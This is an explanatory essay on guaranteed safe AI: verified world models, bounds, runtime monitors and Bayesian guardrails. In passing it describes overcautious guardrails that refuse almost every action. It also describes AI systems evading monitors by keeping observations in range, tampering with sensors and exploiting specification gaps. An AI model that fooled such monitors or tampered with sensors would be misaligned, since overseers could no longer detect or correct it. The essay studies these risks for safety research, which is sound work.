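A world model can therefore be far simpler than the AI system that acts in it. But knowing the rules of chess isn't enough to tell who will win. If an opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn, there are about 590 trillion sequences of ten replies, even when the chess program's own answer to each is fixed. A verifier needs either the computing power to check them all or an argument that covers many at once. A simple model may require less knowledge but much more calculation.

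Greenblatt had already argued that the harder a world model is to run, the harder it is to prove anything about what it predicts. Dalrymple agrees that tighter bounds take more computing time, and wrote, as davidad, that a computer can find sound probabilistic bounds in finite time but that they might not be tight enough. Dalrymple hopes that AI systems will speed up the search for proofs, without being able to make a false proof pass.

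Roger's zero-days resemble chess in this respect. A processor follows published rules, so in principle a flaw in a program can be deduced from those rules and the program's text. Faster proof search can therefore help even if nobody learns anything new about the world. The toxicity of a new molecule can't be calculated this way, because nobody has written down a complete enough set of rules for human biology.

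### Soares's challenge and the missing example

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, explained Dalrymple's 2022 plan in a comment on davidad's post, using the example of two identical strawberries. He described a world model that people would build by hand, with many levels, from quantum chemistry at the bottom to strawberries and plates at the top.

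The "key hope" in Soares's summary is a version of the discrimination requirement, that the credal set must keep enough ordinary probability for workable policies to exist and enough of the worst case to catch dangerous ones. Soares, who was summarising the plan without defending it, also noted that whatever searches for a policy that passes the test puts "adversarial pressure" on the test. If the credal set leaves out some real behaviour, a plan that exploits the gap can pass while doing things the specification was meant to prevent. An ordinary engineer might never propose such a plan, but a powerful search that tries billions of plans may find one.

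Soares asked for a small worked example, and Dalrymple intended to produce one. Soares had in mind a toy world with many possible policies, in which anyone could see that the only policies to pass pursued their goal in a new and milder way. Such an example has to do more than the table of two updates, which only states the bounds for two actions.

Supporters of the plan suggested a video game as a first step in 2023, but nearly two years later they had not agreed on what it should contain. One of them, reviewing progress at that point, still wanted to see an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" and called the complete lack of prototypes the greatest concern about the agenda. Vanessa Kosoy and a colleague developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making with credal sets. A reader who had studied it with Kosoy for half a year replied that neither they nor Kosoy could guess what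 an infra-Bayesian Super Mario would be.

ARIA later invited researchers to build small, self-contained prototypes of its workflow, citing an existing example and asking for similar work in more advanced environments, such as Atari games. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation* (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1m for the first phase of a competition to build the full version, a general-purpose workflow for producing AI agents for particular domains. ARIA then cancelled this machine-learning work.

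As of late 2026, neither Dalrymple nor ARIA appears to have published an example that meets Soares's description. This is only weak evidence that the method fails, because ARIA cancelled the work for other reasons. But a sceptic who reviewed the plan thought early prototypes would probably fail and recommended building them for that reason, and nobody has yet shown that prediction wrong.

A video game would have tested only part of the objection. An Atari game's rules are written in its code, so researchers could in principle obtain a perfect model of it. A successful prototype would show that computers can calculate bounds tight enough for useful play, but not that anyone can bound a world whose rules are unknown.

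### Which tasks the objection rules out

Dalrymple's expectations are closer to Greenblatt's than their disagreement suggests. Under the name davidad, Dalrymple described an AI system that does nothing as "the most likely failure mode", although the fail-safe argument counts this as failing safely. Dalrymple also called the framework for building world models the hard part of the problem and gave the plan about a 30 per cent chance of working in time.

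But Dalrymple expected some ambitious tasks to escape paralysis, such as having robots install solar panels without injuring animals or permanently altering existing structures, while speaking to people only from a highly structured script. The designers have limited each way the robots could do harm. To keep a moving arm away from a dog, the model needs an upper limit on how fast a dog can run, not a prediction of where the dog will go. The script removes the need to model persuasion. Greenblatt's objection has little force here, because the robots can do their job with a small set of familiar actions.

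The objection is much stronger when an AI system is valuable because it does things that nobody expected. The sceptical reviewer's test case was a superhuman AI system that designs a factory for making robots, one more efficient than any that people could design. The system's best ideas would be unfamiliar, and a cautious model that could not tell unfamiliar good designs from unfamiliar dangerous ones would reject them all. Collman made a similar point in reply to davidad, doubting that a system could both help in ways its designers hadn't considered and be incapable of producing harmful output.

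New materials and drugs are also hard cases. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation reported that calculating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Wider error bars would reduce the computation needed, but they could also hide the small effect that makes a molecule poisonous. Open-ended conversation is even harder because almost any sentence could be harmless to one listener and manipulative to another.

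A limit on a dog's speed can support a true guarantee, even though it is neither very detailed nor extremely close to reality. *Constructability*, a proposal to build AI systems from code that people can read, therefore overstates the objection when it describes formal proofs as often unreliable because their model of reality must be both. The description does fit tasks in which small details decide whether an action is harmful, such as designing a drug.

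Software can fall on either side of this division. If an AI system submits arbitrary code, the verifier faces the problem Roger described and will have to reject a lot of safe code. If the system must write code in a restricted form and supply a proof with it, the verifier only has to check the proof, which takes much less intelligence than finding it. The proof still rests on assumptions about the hardware and about what an attacker can do, and someone has to decide whether those are true.

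## The objection that judgment moves into justifying the bounds

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, thinks that guaranteed safe AI leaves open the hardest question, whether its assumptions are true. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds told the framework's supporters that they hadn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Under the framework, developers have to show that a world model matches the real world well enough, where before they had to show that an AI system was safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

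This criticism comes from someone who likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification that describes what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. A proof can connect the first three because they can all be written in a formal language, but reality can't be written that way.

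Andrew Dickson made a similar argument using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified the lander's software, and their guarantee covered faults in the program's design, but not the landing itself or even a software failure caused by a defective transistor. Dickson expected any guarantee for AI to apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann quotes this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but answers that a simplified model is good enough if it is sound. The dispute is then about how anyone could know that the model is sound.

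### Why a proof cannot supply its own premise

A guarantee holds in reality only if the set *M* of behaviours the model allows contains the set *T* of behaviours the real system can produce.

The verifier can't prove that *T* ⊆ *M*, because proofs apply only to formal descriptions and the real system is not one. An engineer could write a more detailed description, *T*′, and prove that *T*′ ⊆ *M*. This can help, since *T*′ may be easier to compare with the equipment, but someone still has to justify *T* ⊆ *T*′. However many descriptions the engineer adds, only evidence about the physical system can support the claim that the most detailed one covers it.

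The vessel's 10-hour guarantee, for example, is true in a factory whose heater can't exceed 3 degrees an hour but false in one whose heater can reach 4, even though the proof is valid in both.

Dickson asked how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser would know that their machine was the one described in its proof, with no manufacturing defects or back doors. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to tie each certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. This would stop a seller from passing off one machine's certificate as another's, but it would not show that the machine behaves as its model describes.

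Even for software, people can disagree about what a proof covers. According to *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries in February 2026. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. If CE Labs is right, the flaws were in unverified code that users of the libraries may run alongside the verified code. Symbolic Software wrote the article and is a party to the dispute, so its account doesn't settle who is right, but a user would have needed to know exactly which code was verified.

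### What a modeller has to judge

To justify a bound, a modeller has to decide which variables can matter, which mechanisms could push them out of range, how far, and under what conditions of use. The table compares these judgments with the ones that go into a predictive model.

| Judgment | In the case of the vessel | What a predictive model needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables can matter | Heat input, cooling, starting temperature, anything people add to the vessel | Only the variables that usually matter |
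| Which mechanisms could push them out of range | A stuck valve, a failed pump, a chemical reaction | The common mechanisms, since rare ones hardly affect average accuracy |
| How far they could go | The largest possible heat input | Typical inputs and their probabilities |
| Under what conditions of use | Which liquid, how warm a room, how often someone services the pump | The same judgment |

For both kinds of model, the modeller has to specify the conditions of use and list the variables and mechanisms, but a bounding model needs a complete list. Suppose a fault heats the vessel by 20 degrees once in 10,000 hours. Leaving the fault out of a predictive model shifts the average hourly change by only 0.002 degrees, which nobody would notice, but leaving it out of a bounding model makes the model false, because the fault can push the temperature past the bound. Bounding therefore requires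 judgment about extremes that prediction doesn't, unless the predictive model also has to forecast rare events, but the modeller can leave out the probabilities.

Widening the ranges already in the model may not make up for a missing mechanism. The model of the vessel guarantees some safe time however large a heat input the modeller allows for. Suppose the vessel is half full of liquid at 40 degrees, and a worker fills it with the same liquid at 70 degrees. The mixture reaches 55 degrees almost immediately. A higher limit on heat input could not have made the guarantee true, because the model had no term for adding hot liquid.

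In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, causing the bridge to collapse. The collapse killed six people. Doubling the allowance for traffic and wind would not have corrected a model of the bridge that left out ships.

The level of detail also determines which failures a model can include. In an online discussion of Dickson's critique, one participant asked how anyone could prove that a ship would not lose power for long enough to hit something. The proof looked impossible at the level of basic physics but was trivial on a circuit diagram, because the power sources on circuit diagrams never fail.

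A complete list of mechanisms is probably hardest to compile in biology. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that they had only recently discovered some that assembles itself into rectangles in the gut. Nobody could have listed a mechanism involving those rectangles before that discovery.

Ammann proposes a bound that would avoid most of this biology. To guarantee that a virus won't infect people, a modeller could check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each check would involve only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The bound would be conservative, since it would also block some helpful gene therapies. But it would save work because nobody would have to predict the course of an illness.

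But Dickson had mentioned that a DNA sequence could do harm either by encoding a new virus or by being inserted directly into a human cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A sequence inserted with CRISPR doesn't need a viral protein to let it into the cell, so Ammann's check could clear a harmful one. Someone has to think of the CRISPR route, because more accurate modelling of the membrane wouldn't reveal it.

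### Does it help to write the assumptions down?

Advocates reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Ammann adds that guaranteed safe AI doesn't clearly need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

Stating the bounds explicitly is an advantage because people can check them. An engineer who reads "heat input at most 3" can look up the heater's rating and object if it is higher. A proof checker also rejects any step that relies on something the modeller has not stated, whereas an informal safety argument can depend on a premise that nobody noticed. Threat modelling, which Hatfield-Dodds prefers, requires much the same list of dangers as a bounding model, but people have to work out by hand how the dangers combine, a task a verifier can help with.

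An omission is harder to spot than a wrong number because a reviewer has to think of what is missing. The vessel's model, for example, has no term for someone pouring in hot liquid. The verifier treats whatever the model leaves out as impossible, so it rules this out even though no line in the model states that assumption.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, accepts the underlying point. He wrote that people can add any belief to their axioms, but that a false one "can undo the guarantees" that depended on it. He proposes following cryptographers, who have reduced the security of many systems to one assumption, that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Because so much depends on this assumption, many researchers have tried to break it. People could come to trust a limit on the strength of a standard grade of steel in the same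 way, but too few would ever examine a list of everything that can go wrong in one particular factory for it to gain that kind of trust.

Ammann would also use narrow AI systems to search for gaps in models and specifications by generating surprising consequences and counterexamples. These systems could well find dangers that a team of engineers had missed. But Ammann doesn't want AI to take over the modelling entirely, because the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception could then end up in the model. People would still have to decide when the list of dangers was long enough.

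### Can physics supply the bounds?

A modeller who could derive the bounds from the laws of physics would not have to rely on a list from memory. Omohundro made this argument in reply to Dickson, who had written that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules. Omohundro cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that quantum field theories come with a specification of where they apply, so once physicists have tested one across a range of energies, they can trust it throughout that range. The current theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity, and the tested range includes all the energies relevant to biology, chemistry and technology. Omohundro put the upper end of the range at about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas chemical bonds involve fewer than 10.

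If Carroll is right, no unknown force will heat the vessel. That rules out one source of missing mechanisms, but probably the least important one, since known physics still allows a pump to fail or a worker to pour in hot liquid.

Critics also replied that nobody can calculate what the theory implies for everyday objects. In the 2024 discussion, a participant who defended the theory's completeness estimated that supercomputers could simulate about two protons or neutrons directly from the theory of the strong force, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. Beyond that, physicists use successive approximations, from nuclei to atoms to materials. The same participant thought that what each approximation leaves out is well understood. A sceptic answered that engineers mostly fit their models to measurements at the scale they care about, and overbuild their systems to suppress effects they can't model.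 Even the defender was inclined to agree that formal verification faced serious limits.

But a modeller can obtain a bound without simulating every particle. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy *E* stays constant, so for a spring of stiffness *k* the weight can never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. The modeller can establish this without calculating the weight's position at any particular time.

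Conservation of energy can also limit the vessel's heat input. If the vessel holds 1,000 litres of water, raising its temperature by 3 degrees takes about 12.6 million joules. A heater would need to supply about 3.5 kilowatts to do this in an hour, so a heater that can't draw more than that can't exceed the limit of 3 degrees an hour. The modeller can therefore use a reading from the heater's power supply instead of a guess, but this doesn't establish that the heater is the only source of heat. The modeller could also count all the chemical energy in the vessel, but for many liquids the bound would then be too large to be useful.

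### Building the system to fit the model

The engineer could also fit a circuit breaker that trips if the heater draws more than 3.5 kilowatts, and a lock on the lid so that nobody can pour anything in. These measures make the model true by changing the vessel. Omohundro recommends the same approach for software. Nobody can predict how long some searches will take, but a programmer can give the program a provable time limit by stopping the search after a fixed time and providing a safe alternative if it hasn't finished.

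This is a strong reply to Hatfield-Dodds where engineers control the equipment. Checking that a breaker works is much easier than predicting everything the heater might do. Judgment still moves into justifying the bound, but the question there is smaller and more familiar.

Sometimes the judgment moves to a committee. One of the position paper's authors has explained that the proposal for DNA synthesisers does not require a proof of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. That would be valuable protection against an AI system trying to order a pathogen, but all the biological judgment would remain with the board.

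Hatfield-Dodds has negotiated a bet with another of the paper's authors about a mechanical lock, which is about as simple as a designed system can be. Under the proposed terms, Hatfield-Dodds wins if by the end of 2026 nobody has produced a formally verified lock design, with a proof that no one can pick it, and built at least three examples. If someone has, the other author wins provided that experts, who may study the design in advance, have tried and failed to pick the lock by the end of 2027.

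Even for a lock, someone has to decide what an attacker might do. Before the two had settled the terms, another participant asked whether using a custom-built device that worked in some very surprising way would count as picking. Someone else replied that any definition would have loopholes, and that finding a good one was a large part of the challenge.

### Watching for the first surprise

If modellers can't be sure that a bound is true, they can at least arrange to find out quickly when it's false. One observation outside the permitted range is enough to refute the model, provided that the sensor is working. Ammann therefore recommends monitoring the system while it runs and keeping a more conservative controller in reserve. In outline, the design works as follows:

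1. Before the AI system starts, the verifier proves that its policy is safe in the model.
2. At each step, a monitor takes the latest observation and the system's action, and calculates the range of next observations that the model allows.
3. If the next observation is inside the range, the AI system stays in control.
4. If it is outside, the monitor hands control to the backup controller, which brings the equipment to a safe state.
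5. Engineers look for the cause and correct the model before they restart the AI system.

Monitoring would protect the vessel whose heater can reach 4, even though the engineers wrongly set the bound at 3 in its model. The model permits at most 41 degrees after the first hour, but a vessel warming at 2 degrees an hour will be at 42. The monitor then raises the alarm and the backup cuts off the heat, with 4 hours to spare.

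The warning comes in time only if the interval between checks, the handover and the recovery together take less time than the danger takes to develop. If an unexpected chemical reaction warms the vessel by 8 degrees an hour, its temperature can rise from 43 degrees at one hourly check to 51 at the next, and the first observation that refutes the model is then the accident.

The backup can also depend on the assumption that has just failed. Suppose the reaction adds 3 degrees an hour, the heater adds another 3 and the cooling removes 2, so the vessel warms from 43 to 47 in an hour. The monitor allowed at most 44, so it raises the alarm. The backup cuts off the heater, but the reaction still warms the vessel by 1 degree an hour more than the cooling removes, and the vessel passes 50 three hours later. The backup's designer had also assumed that all the heat came from the heater. A backup that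 drained the vessel might have worked, but the designer would have needed a reason to think that cutting off the heater might not be enough.

A wider range gives later warnings. With a largest input of 6, the model allows the vessel to warm by 4 degrees an hour. If the cooling pump fails while the heater is adding 3, the vessel warms from 40 to 43 and the monitor raises no alarm. If the heater then rises to 6, the vessel reaches 49 an hour later. The alarm sounds because 49 is above the permitted 47, but the vessel is then only 1 degree below the limit. Choosing the range cautiously makes the bound more likely to be true, but it also makes a mechanism the modeller left out harder to notice.

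Some harms come without warning, and some can't be undone. A monitor can't react to a substance that no sensor measures, and an AI system trying to cause harm could keep every observation within range until its last step. A backup controller can't make a password secret again once an attacker has read it. Monitoring is therefore a good answer to Hatfield-Dodds for slow, reversible and measurable failures, including many in power grids and chemical plants, but for other failures the bound has to be true from the start.

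### Where an error rate would come from

The position paper's allowance for model error, (1 − ε)ⁿ, also requires judgment, because someone has to supply the error rate ε. If ε is 0.001 per step, the guarantee falls to about 37 per cent over 1,000 steps, or about six weeks if each step of the vessel's model is an hour.

This figure is a minimum, since an error in the model may not cause harm, but it is far too low for a safety guarantee. To guarantee safety with 99 per cent probability over the same six weeks, ε must be about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller.

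Dalrymple and colleagues note elsewhere that developers can approve a system for a short period and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again. Over 10 steps, an ε of 0.001 gives a guarantee of 99 per cent. But over a hundred such periods in a row, the guarantee falls back to 37 per cent, unless the checks between them catch some of the model's errors.

The formula also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. Suppose instead that 0.001 is only the overall chance of an error in any particular hour. If a part is certain to fail once during the 1,000 hours, and is equally likely to fail in each, the chance of getting through without an error is zero. If there is a 0.001 chance that the model is wrong from the start and stays wrong, and otherwise it is always right, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Both cases have the same hourly figure,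 so a modeller has to know something about why the model might fail as well as how often.

A statistician can estimate ε from records. If the model's bounds have held for about 3,000 hours without failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the hourly error rate is below 0.001, provided the hours are independent and future hours will be like past ones. Showing that the rate is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 such hours, or 34 years. A company with 100 identical vessels could collect that much data in about four months, but nobody could collect it for a new kind of AI system acting in an economy that it is also changing.

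Even a long log would be a poor guide if something was searching for the model's errors, because an error rate measured on ordinary plans is weak evidence about plans that a powerful search has picked out. Omohundro makes this point about testing: "The statistical correctness of a system doesn't matter to an adversary." Another participant in the discussion of Dickson's critique said that design rules produce safe bridges when engineers want them to stand, but expected to have no trouble designing a bridge that followed every rule and fell down.

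Experts could estimate ε instead, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as their estimates. Omohundro would like precise, provable probabilities that assumptions such as the laws of physics are true, but doubts that "we have the philosophical underpinnings" for them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give strong guarantees because it assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. Anyone who estimates ε from past data makes the same assumption.

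## The proposal to learn the bounds from data

An expert who sets the vessel's largest heat input at 3 degrees an hour commits to one range, which may be wrong. Some researchers would rather start with many hypotheses about how the world works, use data to find which remain plausible, and derive the bound from those.

Two research programmes have developed this idea mathematically. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the position paper on guaranteed safe AI, proposes blocking an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it too high a risk of harm. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism allows each hypothesis to describe only part of the world.

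### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

Bengio argued in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that a superintelligent AI system must not be confidently wrong about which actions cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved theorems addressing this concern. They describe a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could go wrong, because the correct member might be in the minority. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, its estimate cannot be lower than the correct one.

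Some theories fit the data better than others, so the method weights them. Each theory starts with a prior probability. After data arrive, its posterior probability is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory assigned to those data. A guardrail, a program that checks each action just before the AI system takes it, then uses only the theories with high enough posterior probability.

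The developers don't have to write a formal safety specification, but they do need a source of data that carries information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that source to future work.

### Two bounds on the probability of harm

The simpler bound is for independent data, where every observation comes from the same distribution and none affects the next. It rests on four assumptions:

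- The theories form a finite set or an infinite list.
- No two theories give the same probabilities to every observation.
- The true theory is one of them, and its prior probability is above zero.
- The guardrail can calculate the posterior exactly.

Under these assumptions, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it outweighs every other theory. Write *w* for a theory's posterior weight and *h* for the probability of harm it gives to the proposed action. The guardrail picks the theory *c* with the largest product of the two. If *t* is the true theory, then

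*w*(*c*) *h*(*c*) ≥ *w*(*t*) *h*(*t*).

Once *w*(*t*) is at least as large as *w*(*c*), this inequality can hold only if *h*(*c*) ≥ *h*(*t*). The cautious theory's estimate is then an upper bound on the real probability of harm.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes, so a user cannot tell whether the bound holds yet. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an AI system whose actions affect what it observes next.

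The bound for dependent data removes both problems, though there is a small chance, at most δ, that its guarantee fails. Unlucky data can make the true theory look implausible for a while, but with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls below δ times its prior. This holds because the reciprocal of the weight is a positive quantity that does not increase on average, and such quantities rarely grow by a large factor. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 0.2, the chance that its weight ever falls below 0.01 is at most 5 per cent.

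The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, and

*h*(*t*) ≤ the largest *h* among the theories kept.

This holds for every step and every possible action at once. It still requires a finite set or list of theories, an exact posterior and a true theory with a prior above zero.

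### Three theories about a valve

Suppose an operator wants to leave the vessel unattended overnight. The vessel will overheat if a valve sticks open, and the safety specification allows a 5 per cent chance of overheating. The operator considers three theories, in which the valve is good, worn or faulty. Over ten supervised nights, the valve never sticks.

| Theory | Chance of sticking each night | Prior | Chance of ten quiet nights | Posterior | Posterior × chance of sticking |
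|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | 0.5 | 0.904 | 0.810 | 0.008 |
| Worn | 10% | 0.3 | 0.349 | 0.187 | 0.019 |
| Faulty | 40% | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The posterior-weighted average of the three predictions is 2.8 per cent, so a guardrail that used it would let the operator leave. The rule for independent data picks the worn theory, which has the largest product, so its bound is 10 per cent and the operator has to stay. If the valve is worn, this cautious bound equals the true risk, and the average is less than a third of it.

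The dependent-data rule requires the operator to choose α without knowing which theory is true. The safe choice is based on the smallest prior, 0.2, so a 95 per cent guarantee needs α below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. With α at 0.009, the rule keeps all three theories for the first seven quiet nights, and the bound is 40 per cent. The bound then tightens as data accumulate, without anyone choosing a range. The faulty theory drops out on the eighth night, which lowers the bound to 10 per cent. The worn theory drops out on the forty-fourth, which lowers it to 1 per cent, and the operator can go home.

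A class of theories broad enough to describe a whole factory would have to spread its prior much more thinly. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down, a 100-bit theory starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and α must be smaller than that. This does less damage than the tiny weight suggests, because if the good and worn theories both started there, the worn one would drop out after about 760 quiet nights instead of 44.

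The greater difficulty is with theories that agree about everything observed so far but disagree about an action nobody has tried. Existing data cannot separate them, so the more cautious one may determine the bound indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues discuss two such theories. In one, the harm variable stands for real harm, and in the other, for harm that the sensors record. The two make identical predictions until the recording process fails. A low enough α keeps both, and if the true theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering.

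### When the true theory is missing

Now suppose the valve sticks on 60 per cent of frosty nights and never on mild ones. After 44 mild nights the guardrail's bound is 1 per cent, so the operator goes home on the first night of frost. No choice of α would have helped, because all three theories treat every night alike and even the faulty theory's 40 per cent is too low for a frosty night. As in the previous section, the theories are missing a mechanism, and more data from mild nights would only add support for the low bound.

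The paper includes a counterexample in which the posterior never settles. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the prior gives weight to only two theories, that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings between them, and each theory's probability comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. More generally, when the data are independent, the weight gathers on the theories whose predictions of the data are closest to the truth. A theory can be closest on average and still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

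### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. The test had ten arms, each with a known list of ten features that were either present or absent. A hidden list, with 1,024 possible versions, determined which features raised the reward. The true version was always among the 1,024 that the agent considered, and the agent gave each the same prior weight and updated the weights exactly. The test therefore met the theory's hardest requirements by design.

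If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the threshold near the best arm's expected reward, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, with several limits on the probability of an explosion.

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
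|---|---|
| The true probability, which a real guardrail could not know | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| The average over theories | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
| The cautious theory for independent data | Few explosions and little reward |
| The highest estimate among theories kept, with α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, even at high limits |
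| The highest estimate among theories kept, with α near 1 | Few rejections and frequent explosions |

The explosions at a limit of 0.1 would be unsurprising even if the agent had perfect knowledge. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, has a 93 per cent chance of at least one.

The paper does not report how often the guardrails refused safe actions, only that with α near 0 the guardrail rejected "almost all actions". But the guarantee needs α near 0. With 1,024 equally likely versions, a 95 per cent guarantee requires α below about 0.00005.

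With a large α, the estimate was usually too low for actions whose true harm probability was one half. In a separate test, the bound held much more often than the theory guaranteed, but this was because of less dangerous actions. Tuning α by how often the bound held overall would therefore have produced a guardrail that usually underestimated the risk of the more dangerous actions.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops an agent that hands control to a mentor, and proves that it does so for safety on only a constant number of steps. That would be much better than refusing to act. But another of its theorems depends on the prior weight of the true environment, so the class must still contain that environment.

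### Whether averaging over theories beats an ensemble

The theorems also assume a "Bayesian oracle" that can calculate the posterior over theories and the probability of harm under each. One of the paper's co-authors introduced it in a post also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. He agreed there that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The post reproduces a summary in which Bengio proposes to train neural networks to approximate the posterior. Bengio hopes that more computing power will improve the approximation, and therefore the bounds.

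Ryan Greenblatt, whose objection to conservative world models came up earlier, doubts that the posterior is worth the effort. In the online discussion *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, he argued that an ensemble, meaning several neural networks trained from different random starting points, amounts to a few samples from the posterior. Engineers can already build ensembles. If all *N* members of one give an action a tiny probability of harm, one can limit the chance that the full posterior would give it a probability of harm above about 1/*N*.

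An ensemble will usually miss theories with little weight. If a theory has 1 per cent of the posterior, five independent samples will all miss it 95 per cent of the time, and reducing the chance of missing it to 5 per cent takes about 300 samples. The dependent-data guarantee relies on theories with far less weight than this, so it needs more than an ordinary ensemble.

Greenblatt answered that such theories would paralyse the AI system. For example, the theory "predict harm whenever a human wouldn't understand what's going on" would be consistent with past data and would rule out every unfamiliar action. Another participant replied that a usable posterior would let people choose how plausible a theory must be before they act on its prediction of harm, and vary that threshold with the situation. Greenblatt pointed out that people can already adjust the threshold of an ordinary classifier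 or an ensemble.

Skalse defended the Bayesian approach on different grounds, arguing that neural networks often make confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network that was meant to tell types of tank apart learned to tell night from day instead. Skalse thought that ensembles did not seem to help much with this in practice, and that approximating the posterior well might take an extremely large ensemble. Greenblatt asked why a Bayesian method would do better if its prior favored the same networks.

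The little practical evidence in the discussion favours Greenblatt. One participant recalled that in 2021 Adam Gleave had added a small Bayesian component to a large DeepMind language model and found no improvement over an ensemble. This is one person's memory of a single experiment, with models that are now very old. The exploding bandits are better evidence on paralysis, and there too a guardrail that took very implausible theories into account allowed almost nothing.

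Bengio's later work relies more on averages. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it and would estimate the average probability of harm across all plausible interpretations. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, it would report an intermediate risk instead of picking one of them. Averaging guards against overconfidence but doesn't bound the risk, as the worn valve illustrates.

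A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), explicitly argues for safety relative to the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth, and excludes harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data. This narrower claim is easier to prove, but someone else still has to ensure that the model matches the world.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to do without a complete true theory. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the physical world would be far too complex for any agent inside it to use. They therefore let a model *M* assign each action *a* a credal set *M*(*a*) of probability distributions over the next observation. The real environment is consistent with *M* if the true distribution always lies in that set, whatever has happened so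 far. The environment can change over time or react to the agent, and several models can be consistent with it.

For the valve, one such model might put the chance of sticking between 0 and 10 per cent on mild nights and between 0 and 100 per cent on frosty ones. These bounds hold for the valve that sticks only in frost, although the model doesn't explain why frost matters. On frosty nights the bound rules nothing out, so the operator has to stay. The modeller still had to suspect that the weather might matter, because a range of 0 to 10 per cent for every night would have been false.

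*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make a certain average number of leisure trips, which the algorithm can learn. Whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average number of trips but not how they divide between the two destinations. The algorithm learns the regular part of the world, here the average, and plans for the worst case in the rest.

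The agent chooses by the maximin rule, which means that it takes the action whose worst case is best:

choose *a* to maximise the smallest expected reward that any distribution in *M*(*a*) gives.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It keeps choosing it even if the first arm gives more reward for a long time, because the hypothesis allows the probabilities to change at every step, so the first arm could still get worse.

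### What a regret bound promises

An agent that starts out not knowing which model is true has to learn it. Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, which here compares the agent with someone who knew the true model but could not foresee what would happen within it. Let *V* be the best worst-case reward per round that such a person could guarantee. Over *T* rounds, the regret is

*T* × *V* − the agent's expected total reward.

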